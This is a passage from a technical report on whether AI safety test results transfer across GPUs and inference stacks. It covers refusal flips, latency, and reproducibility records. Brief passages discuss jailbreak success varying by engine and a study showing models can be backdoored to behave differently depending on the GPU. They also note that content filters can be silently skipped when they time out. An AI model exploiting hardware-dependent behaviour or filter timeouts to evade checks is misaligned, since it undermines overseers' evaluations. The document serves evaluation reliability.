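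The engine could plausibly explain a gap of that size. When Pape and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts on a single H100, the success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 points across six engines. Some of that may be chance. On a test of 100 requests with a success rate near 50%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 5 points across fresh attempts. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Pape and colleagues compared the H100 with the L40 only on maths, so that comparison can't show whether jailbreak results would change with the GPU.

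Developers of jailbreak tests have generally expected small effects. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes tests from 2024, calls randomness from GPU computations "usually negligible" and estimates that using a hosting company for some models has an effect of at most 1% to 3%. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for such tests, states that results may vary slightly with the hardware even with fixed seeds, and attributes this to batch size and prompt templates whose content changes.

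### Agents and dangerous capabilities

Agents are language models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a database. When agents are tested, a difference in software can look like a difference in safety. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that vLLM rejected requests that offered the model tools unless the server was started with the right options. SGLang accepted the requests but, by default, returned the model's tool calls as ordinary text. An agent that tries to delete a patient's record would look harmless on such a stack because the command would never run, but the command would run in production if the right options were set.

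Agents also write long outputs, so an agent's runs on two different GPUs will almost certainly diverge, and comparing single runs step by step would reveal little. It is better to measure how often the agent does something dangerous over many runs.

The best indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests comes from the ordinary benchmarks, where average scores showed no sign that either the A100 or the L40S made models more capable. The score on a test with only 30 long tasks could still vary by several tasks, as the AIME scores did. A model that scores just below a safety limit on the A100 could easily score above it on the L40S, or on a second A100 run.

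### What the pharmacy can infer

The batch-size studies found flip rates from 0.00% to 2.39%, which suggests that between 0 and 5 of the pharmacy's 200 dangerous requests would flip. This estimate is rough because a new GPU often changes more kernels than a new batch size does and could cause more flips. The pharmacy's model may also be larger than the ones Kadadekar tested, and nobody has shown whether larger models refuse more consistently.

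A large drop in the refusal rate would be surprising if the two stacks differed only in rounding. If the model refused 180 requests on the L40S instead of 198, the engineers should first suspect the prompt template, the engine's settings, the number format or a faulty kernel.

All these estimates come from models that nobody had deliberately altered to behave differently across hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) showed with image models that someone can prepare a model so that its behaviour depends on the GPU. Flip rates from ordinary models therefore put no upper limit on how much a tampered model's behaviour might change in production.

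## Whether latency measured in development holds in production

A correct answer can still be unsafe if it arrives too late. Suppose a car's braking controller ignores any detection that takes longer than 50 ms. If the model takes 60 ms to detect a pedestrian, the controller responds as if the model had missed them. For such a system, latency (the time from an input's arrival to the finished output) is a safety result.

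A delay can also make a system skip a safeguard. Many chatbots use a content filter, a separate model that blocks harmful prompts and replies. Microsoft states that if the filter in its Azure AI service is down or can't finish in time, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The application still receives the usual success code, so its developers have to check inside the response for an error message to know that the filter didn't run. Microsoft is describing how the service is designed, not reporting that harm occurred. But if the pharmacy's filter worked the same way and ran more slowly on the L40S, more replies would go unfiltered, even if the filter's accuracy hadn't changed.

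Agent tests often have time limits too. Terminal-Bench (2025), which tests agents on command-line tasks, withdrew one company's leaderboard score because the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench has since adjusted the time, processing power and memory it allows for its tasks, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in Terminal-Bench scores between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources.

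None of these cases involved a change of GPU, but a slower GPU would use up a time limit in the same way. This matters most for dangerous-capability tests, because an agent that runs out of time on a slow development GPU may finish the same task on a faster production GPU.

### Timings on two Jetson boards

In the 2021 study that counted label flips on the Jetson Xavier NX and AGX, Shafi and colleagues also timed 13 models. When each board ran its own engine, seven of the models were slower on the AGX than on the NX. The researchers had expected the AGX to be faster, since it has more multiprocessors and faster memory, and they had set its clock slightly higher.

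They also built each engine three times on the AGX. The table gives average times in milliseconds for five of the models.

| Model | NX | AGX, first build | AGX, second build | AGX, third build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.65 | 13.94 | 9.15 | 9.02 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11.97 | 10.98 | 13.25 | 12.13 |
| VGG-16 | 111.77 | 113.45 | 129.5 | 124.7 |
| FaceNet | 18.28 | 22.67 | 22.54 | 21.96 |
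| FCN-ResNet-18 | 18.76 | 29.87 | 34.56 | 35.23 |

ResNet-18 counts as one of the seven slower models only because the comparison used the first build. With either of the others, the AGX would have been faster. The opposite is true of MobileNet, which was faster on the AGX in the first build and slower in the next two. The other six models that were slower on the AGX remained slower in all three builds, so rebuilding doesn't explain everything. (The NX column shows only one build, and the paper notes that rebuilding changed the times there as well.)

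Shafi and colleagues found three causes. The first was the time taken to copy the engine into the GPU's memory, which their measurements included. When ResNet-18's NX engine ran on the NX, copying took about 9 of the 12.65 ms and computation took 3.68 ms. A production system normally copies the engine once, when it starts, so its time per image would be lower than these figures. Copying may also explain much of ResNet-18's drop from 13.94 to about 9 ms. The paper lists the model's AGX engine at 52 MB, more than twice the size of the NX engine, and the AGX engine was also slow on the NX.

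With copying excluded, the NX engine for FaceNet took 12.6 ms on the NX and 17.1 ms on the AGX. Some individual kernels were also slower on the AGX, including one in this engine that took 2.2 ms on the NX and 4.4 ms on the AGX. Shafi and colleagues don't explain why a kernel would run more slowly on the larger board.

The third cause was that the builder chose different kernels in each build. In three AGX builds of Inception-v4, one kernel ran nine, eight and six times.

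The profiler used for timing, nvprof, also slowed the models down. Without it, Inception-v4's time on the NX fell from 59.9 to 31.6 ms. The AGX was still slower, at 42.6 ms, and it was also slower on the only other model for which times without nvprof are reported. A newer profiler, NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, can have a similar effect. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) found that it halved the number of images their boards processed per second.

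The follow-up audit gives better evidence about how rebuilding affects latency, because its times seem to exclude the copying. Shafi and colleagues timed three TensorRT builds of ResNet-18 on the AGX at 3.93, 5.34 and 6.21 ms. For each of ten models, the slowest build took 3% to 60% longer than the fastest. When they reused the first build's kernel choices, the three ResNet-18 times were 3.93, 3.93 and 3.94 ms.

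For nine of the ten models, the first build was the fastest and the third the slowest. If the order were random, this would happen less than once in a million times. The paper may list the builds by speed, or the board may have been warming up, in which case rebuilding didn't cause the whole difference.

Latency can also vary between builds even when the output labels don't. Engines built with AutoTVM always produced the same labels, but three AutoTVM builds of ResNet-18 took 3.65, 4.98 and 5.78 ms on the NX.

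Both studies used CUDA 10.1, which is many versions old, so their figures can't predict the speed of a current engine. But NVIDIA still warns that engines built from the same network can differ slightly in performance as well as output. A forum post about the newer TensorRT 8.6, orong13's *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*, describes two engines whose speeds differed mainly in a single layer. This is weak evidence, because orong13 built the engines with different scripts and never stated the cause.

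The fastest number format can also change with the hardware. Chakraborty and colleagues found that INT8 was the fastest format on a Jetson Orin Nano. On the older Jetson Nano, the detector YOLOv8n ran twice as fast in FP16 as in any other format, because that board can't run many layers in INT8 and runs them in FP32 instead.

### Why language models have no single speed ratio

Reading a prompt and writing a reply depend on different properties of the GPU, so a language model's timings may not all change by the same factor on new hardware. If one test takes twice as long on the production GPU as on the development GPU, doubling the other development timings can give badly wrong estimates.

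Consider a model with 8 billion weights in BF16, which take up 16 GB. While reading a prompt, the GPU processes many tokens together, so the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, that makes

2 × 8 billion × 4,000 = 64 trillion operations

An H100 (in its faster version, called SXM) can do at most about 989 trillion BF16 operations a second, so it needs at least 65 ms. An L40S can do about 362 trillion and needs at least 177 ms, or 2.7 times as long. (Datasheets also print figures about twice as high, but these apply only to matrices in which half the weights are zero.)

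While writing a reply, the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory for every token. The calculation is tiny by comparison, so memory speed sets the limit:

H100: 16 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 4.8 ms per token

L40S: 16 GB ÷ 864 GB/s = 18.5 ms per token

Here the L40S takes 3.9 times as long. The overall ratio for a request is between 2.7 and 3.9, depending on the lengths of the prompt and the reply.

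The pharmacy is moving from an A100, which can do about 312 trillion operations a second. For this move, one of the two ratios suggests that latency will fall, and the other suggests that it will rise.

| GPU | Reading 4,000 tokens, at least | Writing each token, at least | Both, with a reply of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 205 ms | 10.3 ms | 3.3 s |
| L40S | 177 ms | 18.5 ms | 5.7 s |
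| H100 | 65 ms | 4.8 ms | 1.5 s |

The pharmacy's engineers measured only how long the model took to start replying. On that measure, the L40S could look slightly better than the A100, but customers would wait much longer for the L40S to finish the reply.

These are lower bounds for a single request, because they leave out the extra work of attention, kernel launches, the network and any waiting. Real software also runs below a GPU's maximum speed. In the forum thread *Unexpected performance for INT8 ResNet50 on Jetson AGX Orin MAXN*, a reply describes 42 trillion operations a second as good for a GPU with a maximum of 85 trillion. If the software reaches 50% of the maximum on one GPU and 70% on another, the ratio between their speeds changes too.

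When a GPU handles several requests together, it can read the weights once for the whole batch, but it also has to read the stored attention data for each request. For Llama 3.1 8B in BF16, this data takes about 0.5 GB per 4,000 tokens, so reading it for 32 requests of that length moves about as much data as reading the weights. The attention data also has to fit in memory alongside the weights. A 48 GB L40S has room for about 60 of these requests and an 80 GB H100 for about 120, and any more have to wait.

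A time limit could also distort an agent test. By the same arithmetic, an L40S could generate at most about 16,000 tokens in five minutes for a single agent using this model, and an H100 about 63,000. A task that needs 30,000 tokens would be impossible within that limit on the L40S but might be easy on the H100.

Even the H100 and H200, which gave bit-identical results in Cankaya's tests, differ in speed. The H200 reads memory at about 4,800 GB/s, which lowers the minimum time per token from 4.8 ms on the H100 to 3.3 ms.

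### Clock speed, heat, first runs and shared load

The same engine can run at different speeds on the same GPU. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarking* warns that two runs can differ by "tens of percent" if the clock changes freely in one and stays fixed in the other, or if the GPU overheats partway through.

By default, a GPU lowers its clock when idle and raises it when work arrives. It also lowers the clock if it reaches its power limit or, on most GPUs, about 85°C. In the audit, fixing the AGX's clock at 1,033 MHz reduced the latency of TensorRT engines by 6% to 41%, depending on the model. Jetson boards also have power modes that limit how much power they can use. A result from the highest mode may not apply to a battery-powered robot that runs in a lower one.

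A test can underestimate production latency if it draws less power than the production workload. If the test program pauses between inputs, the GPU uses less power on average and can keep a higher clock than it could under constant load. All-black test images can have a similar effect because, according to NVIDIA, processing zeros takes less power than processing ordinary values.

The first run is often slow, partly because some software compiles the model when the first input arrives. Even with a finished TensorRT engine, the first inference after a change in input size can take longer because the engine must recompute the sizes of its internal arrays. Discarding the first few timings gives a steadier average but may hide a delay that users experience after every restart.

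Sharing the hardware with other programs can have the largest effect on latency. TensorRT's builder normally chooses kernels by timing them on an idle GPU, and NVIDIA says these choices may be poor when several programs share the GPU in production. Competition for the CPU can also add delay. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran four copies of a model at once on the Jetson Nano, the time for one batch roughly doubled, partly because the copies had to wait for the CPU.

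Waiting time grows much faster than processing time on a busy server. Suppose a content filter handles one request at a time and receives 20 a second at random moments. It takes 20 ms per request on the development GPU and 40 ms on the production GPU, on average. If processing times also vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time including the wait:

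average time = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the GPU is busy)

Development: 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 33 ms

Production: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 200 ms

In this invented example, a GPU that is half as fast makes the average request take six times as long. If the system skips the filter after 100 ms, about 5% of requests would go unfiltered on the development GPU and 61% on the production GPU. Real traffic won't follow the formula exactly. Testing one request at a time would show only the increase from 20 to 40 ms.

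### How to measure latency

NVIDIA's benchmarking tool, trtexec, is a good start, but it measures latency under narrow conditions. By default, it warms up for at least 200 ms, runs for about three seconds on random inputs and leaves out the time for moving data to and from the GPU. In one of NVIDIA's examples, it completed only 60 runs in that time, so the 99th percentile it reported (the time within which 99% of runs finish) was the slowest run.

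To support a claim about production, engineers need a longer and more realistic test:

1. Use the production GPU model in the production server or device, with the same power mode, power limit and cooling. Fixing the clock helps when comparing two builds, but the final measurement should use the production setting. For language models, NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM Benchmarking* recommends letting the clock vary, because fixing it at the maximum can cause overheating.
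2. Build the engine several times and time every build. If production will use one saved engine file, time that file.
3. Warm up the engine with every input size it will receive. Record the first runs separately.
4. Keep the test going until the temperature stops rising, and log the clock speed, temperature and power use throughout. Turn detailed profilers off.
5. Replay real inputs at the rate expected at the busiest time, with the other production programs running. Send each request on schedule, even if the previous one hasn't finished. A test that waits for each reply before sending the next request will never create a queue.
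6. Time the whole path. In the audit, ResNet-18 took about 22 ms from camera image to final label, and around 15 ms of that was preparing the image on the CPU.
7. Report the mean, the 99th percentile and the share of requests that missed the deadline. For a language model, report the time to the first token and the time per later token separately.

Mean latency can hide rare delays. If 98 requests take 20 ms and two take 500 ms, the mean is about 30 ms, well under a 50 ms deadline, even though two requests missed it. Checking the 99th percentile may not be enough either, because a system that processes 30 camera frames a second will have a frame slower than that about every three seconds.

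### The slowest run and the worst case

For a braking system, engineers want to know the worst-case execution time, the longest the program could ever take on that hardware. The slowest run in a test gives only a minimum for this time, since a later run could be slower.

More runs help, but less than one might hope. If n independent runs all meet the deadline, the true rate of missed deadlines is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

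3 ÷ n

After 10,000 runs without a missed deadline, the 95% confidence limit still allows a miss rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At 30 pictures a second, that would mean about 32 missed deadlines an hour. To show with the same confidence that misses happen less than once in 1,000 hours, the engineers would need about 3,000 hours of testing without a miss.

Latency measurements carry over only if production conditions match the test. Measurements taken in a cool garage with two cameras running don't show how fast the system will run on a hot day with eight. Measurements from before the inference engine was rebuilt also don't apply to the new build, unless it reuses the same kernel choices.

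In the audit's section on worst-case execution time, Shafi and colleagues divide the response time into reading the image, preparing it, running the model and processing the output. For a single camera, they treat every step except running the model as constant, based on measurements with 500 images. This shows where the time usually goes, but it doesn't prove an upper limit, because any of the four steps could still take longer.

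Proving a limit on latency would require analyzing every path through the program and every relevant state of the hardware, including what happens when several programs compete for memory. That is very hard with TensorRT because NVIDIA doesn't publish its internal details. Engineers who can't prove a limit can still decide what happens when an answer is late. The braking controller could treat a missing result as a fault and slow the car down, and the pharmacy's chatbot could hold back each reply until the filter has checked it.

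## Choosing the test hardware and fixing the configuration

The pharmacy's engineers could avoid most of these problems by testing on an L40S. Cloud companies rent out single GPUs by the hour, so running 1,200 test inputs on one would probably be cheap. Testing on the production GPU is harder for teams whose GPU is inside a car or belongs to a customer. The table lists where a test can run, starting with the option that supports the strongest claims.

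| Where the test runs | What the result can support | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The production system itself | Bits, answers, score and response time | Takes capacity from customers, and may not exist until late in the project |
| Another machine with the same GPU model and stack | The same, if batch sizes, load and cooling also match | An extra machine |
| Another GPU with the same compute capability | Score, and probably most answers | No use for response time |
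| A GPU with a different architecture | Score on a large test | Many texts will differ, and no use for response time |
| Software that imitates the production GPU | Bits, for the few models and kernels it covers | Very slow, and no use for response time |

Even if the engineers have access to the production system, they should take one server out of service for the test. Sending 200 dangerous requests to the live chatbot could set off its abuse alarms, and the extra load would slow replies to customers.

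A test machine of the same kind is nearly as good as the production machine itself. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's AI service, which lets outsiders check a reply by rerunning the request. They ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 servers with the same software. For each run, they stored a hash of the prompt, the token scores and the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs.

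No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, but one different bit in one score is enough to change the hash, even if the reply stays the same. The scores differed by only about 0.0000001, far less than the typical 0.063-nat shift between GPUs running ordinary BF16 models, so most replies were probably the same.

Identical machines can also give different results because one of them is faulty. Alves and colleagues traced some of their early variation to bad memory, and dealt with it by making sure the GPUs' built-in error correction was on.

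Tests on the A100 are still useful for everyday development. If a new version of the model gets only 700 of 1,000 questions right there, the engineers can reject it without testing it on an L40S.

### Imitating a GPU in software

Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts every bit that a language model produces on a particular NVIDIA GPU. It is meant for inspectors who want to check a server's output without owning the same hardware.

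The program imitates each rounding step. For the tensor cores, it follows the behaviour worked out by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues. For exponentials, Cankaya fed the GPU every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table. The program also has to add numbers in the same order as each kernel, and round once instead of twice wherever the compiler merged two operations.

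Cankaya tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, the program's results exactly matched those from the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens of input, they matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared.

The program covers only NVIDIA GPUs and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and which, according to Cankaya, include most leading models. On H100-type GPUs with fewer than 250 tokens of input, cuBLAS sometimes picks kernels that the program can't imitate, because NVIDIA keeps their workings secret. Cankaya built the program around the kernels in CUTLASS and cuBLAS, so somebody would have to analyse a TensorRT engine's kernels before it could predict that engine's output.

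Speed is another problem. Cankaya estimates that checking a random sample of requests from a large AI service would require tens to hundreds of CPUs. Renting an L40S is much easier for the pharmacy.

### TensorRT's compatibility settings

The engineers might prefer to build one engine and run the same file on both GPUs. TensorRT has three settings for this.

| Setting | GPUs on which the engine loads | Speed |
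|---|---|---|
| Default | Same compute capability, with a warning if other features differ | Fastest on the GPU that built it |
| Same compute capability | Same compute capability, without the warning | Can be slower |
| Ampere and later | Compute capability 8.0 or higher | Generally the slowest |

Only the last setting would give the pharmacy a file that loads on both the A100 (8.0) and the L40S (8.9). NVIDIA publishes no figures for the speed lost, since it depends on the model and input size. The engineers would have to time a portable engine against an ordinary one. The middle setting also allows FP8 and FP4 (a 4-bit format), which the Ampere setting presumably rules out because the A100 can't use them.

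A default engine loads with only a warning on a GPU that has the same compute capability as the one it was built on but a different number of multiprocessors, cache size or memory bus width. If a team can't build an engine for every GPU, NVIDIA suggests using the RTX 4080's engine on an RTX 4090, and expects only a small loss of speed in most cases.

Both portable settings turn these warnings off. If a cloud company replaces the pharmacy's L40S with an L4, a much smaller GPU with the same compute capability, a portable engine could load without any sign that the hardware has changed. The engineers therefore need to check the GPU model themselves.

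By default, the loader also rejects an engine unless its TensorRT version matches exactly, including the build number. A version-compatible engine file includes a copy of the builder's small runtime program, which later versions of TensorRT use to run the engine. This lets the pharmacy update TensorRT without rebuilding the engine, although the engine can run more slowly. Because the file contains program code, NVIDIA warns against loading one from an untrusted source.

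Portability doesn't always help with testing. An engineer can build an engine on Linux for use on Windows but can't run it on the Linux machine. The two portable hardware settings also don't work on JetPack, the software for Jetson boards, or on DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's software for cars.

### Whether a portable engine gives the same bits

NVIDIA's description of these settings covers whether an engine will load and how fast it will run, but includes no guarantee that the engine will produce bit-identical output on different GPUs.

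A portable engine should at least reduce the differences between the A100 and the L40S, because both GPUs run the same tactics chosen by the builder. Results could still differ, because the two GPUs have different tables for exponentials, and a kernel might look up the number of multiprocessors at run time and split its sums accordingly.

Results are even more likely to differ on an H100, because its tensor cores also add numbers differently. Two GPUs with the same compute capability are the most likely to match, but they too can have different numbers of multiprocessors.

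The pharmacy can check this by running the same inputs through its engine file on both GPUs and comparing the raw scores bit by bit. If all the scores match, that is good evidence that the GPUs give the same results at the input and batch sizes tested. If any differ, the engineers should treat the A100 and L40S as different stacks, even though they run the same file.

### The record to keep

According to Cankaya, five facts are enough to reproduce a language model's computation exactly on NVIDIA GPUs, as long as the software uses no atomic additions. The first five rows of this table list them. The last two rows cover compiled engines and how the software forms prompts and picks tokens.

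| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Determines how the tensor cores and special function units round |
| Exact weights, in the number format used for serving | Compression changes the weights |
| How the GPUs share the model, separately for prefill and decoding | Can change the order of addition |
| Versions of the driver, CUDA, inference engine, attention software and any custom kernels | Determine which kernels run |
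| Batch size at every step | Can change which kernels run |
| Hash of the engine file, with the timing cache and build log | Shows which build the engineers tested |
| Prompt template, decoding settings and random seed | Determine the prompt and the choice of tokens |

Batch size is the only one of Cankaya's five facts that normally changes while the server is running. Most servers add new requests to a batch as others finish, so the size can change from one token to the next. Recording it adds one number per step. If the server mixes requests whose prompts it is still processing with requests for which it is already generating replies, the record must also include each request's length and stage.

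Software versions have to be exact. Engineers often package software as a container image and refer to it by a name such as "latest", which may later point to a different image. Alves and colleagues require a hash of the image instead, along with the exact versions of CUDA and the GPU driver.

A record like this also helps someone who has to judge another company's claim. Suppose the company gives false details for a share p of its requests. An inspector who picks k requests at random and reruns them exactly has a chance of

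1 − (1 − p)^k

of catching at least one. If 1 request in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 gives a 96% chance. The inspector needs the same hardware or an accurate imitation of it, because otherwise an honest record would also fail the check.

For response times, the record should include the power mode, clock limits and cooling as well.

### Keeping the build that passed

The easiest way to reduce variation is to build the engine on an L40S, test that file and copy it to every L40S server. Each server can check the file's hash against the test record before loading it. Reusing one engine file removes all the variation between builds without slowing inference, but it doesn't remove the effects of batch size or driver updates.

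The engineers will eventually have to rebuild the engine, perhaps because they have retrained the model. They can reuse the earlier kernel choices with NVIDIA's editable timing cache. They enable it for the first build and keep the cache file and the log. The log lists the available tactics for each layer and the one the builder selected. Before the next build, they can edit the cache to assign a specific tactic to a layer, and the builder has to use it.

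Shafi and colleagues tested this idea on the Jetson boards with an older version of TensorRT, using a text file that listed the kernel for every layer. With the file, disagreements between rebuilt engines fell to zero for all four board and model combinations they tried, and the running times of the three builds of each of ten models differed by at most 0.02 ms.

All of these rebuilds were on the same board. Nobody tried the Xavier AGX's list on the Xavier NX, so the experiment doesn't show that a saved list would make two GPUs give the same results. The list might not work on the other GPU if that GPU can't run some of the kernels.

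Reusing kernel choices also preserves any faulty kernel among them. The compiler AutoTVM guards against this by rejecting any kernel whose output differs from the unoptimised version's by more than about 0.1%. Shafi and colleagues say this check is why AutoTVM's rebuilt engines always agreed. That seems doubtful, since ordinary rounding differences are usually small enough to pass. But the check should catch a kernel that computes the wrong thing.

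NVIDIA (2026) is planning a similar tool for cars, a "reference checker" that will run each compiled kernel on the target board with extreme test inputs and compare the output with a separate calculation on a CPU. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, the tool will identify the layer.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines did this for matrix multiplications by using the same kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which made them about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

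Attention was harder because ordinary kernels split a long text into a number of pieces that depends on the load. They do this to keep the GPU's multiprocessors busy when there are few requests. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead. A text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the order of addition never changes.

With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the kernels, and newer ones seem to be faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with "minimal performance overhead". The model's developers couldn't use cuBLAS because it doesn't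 guarantee batch invariance.

*Detent* (2026) describes a way to switch between several batch-invariant kernels without letting the batch influence the choice. It also summarises three other methods:

- CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with extra rows during decoding so that it always has the same size.
- LLM-42 generates tokens with fast ordinary kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order and takes back any that differ.
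- TBIK uses one order of addition for any number of GPUs. This could help if a model needs more L40S cards than A100s.

The inference engine vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode that engineers can turn on with a single setting. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required compute capability 9.0 or higher, which excluded both of the pharmacy's GPUs. The current version requires only 8.0 on NVIDIA GPUs and also supports some AMD and Intel hardware. The mode is still in beta, and its developers warn that it may reduce performance.

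It hasn't always worked. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant and that results varied by model and GPU. They didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes an automatic test of the mode that passed on other hardware but sometimes failed on L4 GPUs, which have the same compute capability as the L40S. The pharmacy should therefore send the same request in batches of different sizes on the L40S and check that the scores match.

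Batch invariance doesn't ensure that two GPU models produce the same output. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version, even in batch-invariant mode. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on generating batch-invariant kernels automatically, likewise defines batch invariance only within one fixed hardware and software environment, where the output for an input must stay identical when the rest of the batch changes.

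The restriction is justified because a batch-invariant kernel still uses the GPU's own tensor cores and exponential tables. vLLM also has matrix settings tuned for particular architectures, including the L40S's but apparently not the A100's.

Batch-invariant kernels make a comparison of the two GPUs easier to interpret. If batch size no longer affects the answers on either GPU, it can't cause any answers to flip between them.

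### Higher precision

Among the methods here that don't require a particular GPU, FP32 has the best evidence across GPU models. Yuan and colleagues compared number formats on their twelve set-ups, which included the A100 and the L40S. The table shows the share of the 500 MATH500 problems for which at least two set-ups produced different text.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
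| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |

The differences that remained in FP32 also appeared much later in the text. For the first model, outputs diverged after an average of 1,826 tokens in FP32, compared with 65 in BF16.

FP32 uses more memory and is slower than BF16. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 GB in FP32, which would leave only 16 GB on an L40S for everything else. The GPU would also need at least 37 ms to generate each token, twice as long as in BF16.

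Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to save memory. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each matrix multiplication. All the calculations still run in FP32, but the model uses 34% less memory than it would in full FP32. With LayerCast, one reasoning model scored 43.33% on AIME on each of six A100 set-ups, the same as in full FP32. These scores don't include the L40S, so they don't show that LayerCast makes the A100 and L40S agree, although the FP32 results suggest that it would help.

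Higher precision helps with transfer only if the production server uses it too. If the pharmacy tests in FP32 and serves customers in BF16, its test results will be very repeatable, but they will come from a different computation than the one its customers get. With TensorRT, the engineers would also have to turn off TF32 to get full FP32 precision.

### Using one GPU model everywhere

The pharmacy could also use the L40S for both testing and production. Alves and colleagues have a strict version of this policy, which requires everyone who runs or checks a request to use the same GPU model. Their kernels always add numbers in a fixed order and, by their figures, reach 95% to 98% of cuBLAS's speed on H100-type GPUs. They also ban software that chooses kernels by timing them, which would rule out an ordinary TensorRT build.

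Using a single GPU model for both development and production is the only option here, apart from testing on the production system itself, that deals with response time as well as answers. However, the company can't add cheaper or older cards when demand rises, and it has a problem if the supplier runs out.

If the pharmacy does need several GPU models, it can build and test a separate engine for each, since testing on one wouldn't cover the others, and record which engine produced each customer's answer. Alves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after their A100 and H100 results differed, and proposed separate groups of checkers for each architecture.

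### What safety rules say about target hardware

Aircraft and car makers have long had to decide how much testing they can do away from the final hardware. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers run some tests on an emulator or an ordinary computer, but it calls for selected tests on the target computer because some errors appear only there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies a similar principle to machine learning in its 2024 guidance. It says developers should identify how the hardware and software that will run the model differ from those used in training, and assess the possible effects. They should also check that converting and optimising the model hasn't harmed the properties they had established for it.

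ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, has a comparable rule for tests of individual software components. If developers don't run these tests in the target environment, they must analyse the differences to specify further tests on the target. None of the three documents sets a general limit on how many of a model's answers may change.

NVIDIA's software for cars shows why tests on the target hardware are necessary. It includes a safety runtime, which runs models in the car, and a "proxy" runtime for development machines. NVIDIA (2023) describes the proxy as an uncertified version of the safety runtime for platforms without safety certification. In that release, the proxy ran on any GPU with compute capability 8.x, while the safety runtime ran only on 8.7, the version in NVIDIA's Orin chip for cars.

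NVIDIA warned that the safety runtime could be slower than the proxy when using CUDA graphs, a feature that launches many kernels together, because it had to do more error checking. The same release fixed a fault that had reduced the safety runtime's INT8 accuracy by about 5% on some image models compared with the standard runtime, a loss that a team testing only on the standard runtime would have missed.

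In the 2026 release, models that use sines and cosines may not load on the safety runtime, and NVIDIA suggests running them on the proxy until it releases a fix. A model could therefore pass every test on the proxy and then fail to load in the car. NVIDIA also requires engineers to turn off hardware compatibility for safety engines, so those engines can't be portable.

Outside these industries, the rules are looser. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for speed, requires each system in its main category to reach a minimum accuracy on the same hardware used for the speed test. The minimum is usually 99% of the original model's score, or 99.9% in the stricter versions of some tests. This rules out engines that gain speed by giving many more wrong answers, but it doesn't limit flips. For example, Rane's INT8 version of ResNet-50 would easily meet the 99% minimum, even though 4% of its labels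 had changed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for reproducible safety evaluations from developers of the most capable models. It lists documentation of the computing environment as one form of evidence, but doesn't specify that this must include the GPU model, the inference engine or the batch size. Anyone who relies on such an evaluation may have to ask the developer for those details.

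## Running a test of whether results transfer

The pharmacy's engineers now have an L40S engine, a record of how they built it and a set of A100 results. To find out whether the results transfer, they run the same inputs on both stacks and compare the outcomes input by input. Comparing only the overall scores would waste information, because most prompts are easy for both stacks or hard for both, and pairing removes the variation from that shared difficulty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ignoring the pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

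### State the claim and the margin

"The results transfer" is too vague to test. For refusals, a testable claim might be: "On harmful requests like those our customers send, this L40S engine complies at most 1 percentage point more often than the A100 engine that passed." This claim covers only an increase in compliance. If the L40S engine refused more harmless questions, that would be a separate problem needing its own margin.

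The equivalence margin should depend on how much harm a change could do. If the chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 100 extra harmful answers a month. A pharmacy that can't accept that many needs a smaller margin and therefore more prompts. For the most dangerous requests, the engineers may prefer to use a fixed list and require the L40S engine to refuse every request on it that the development engine refused.

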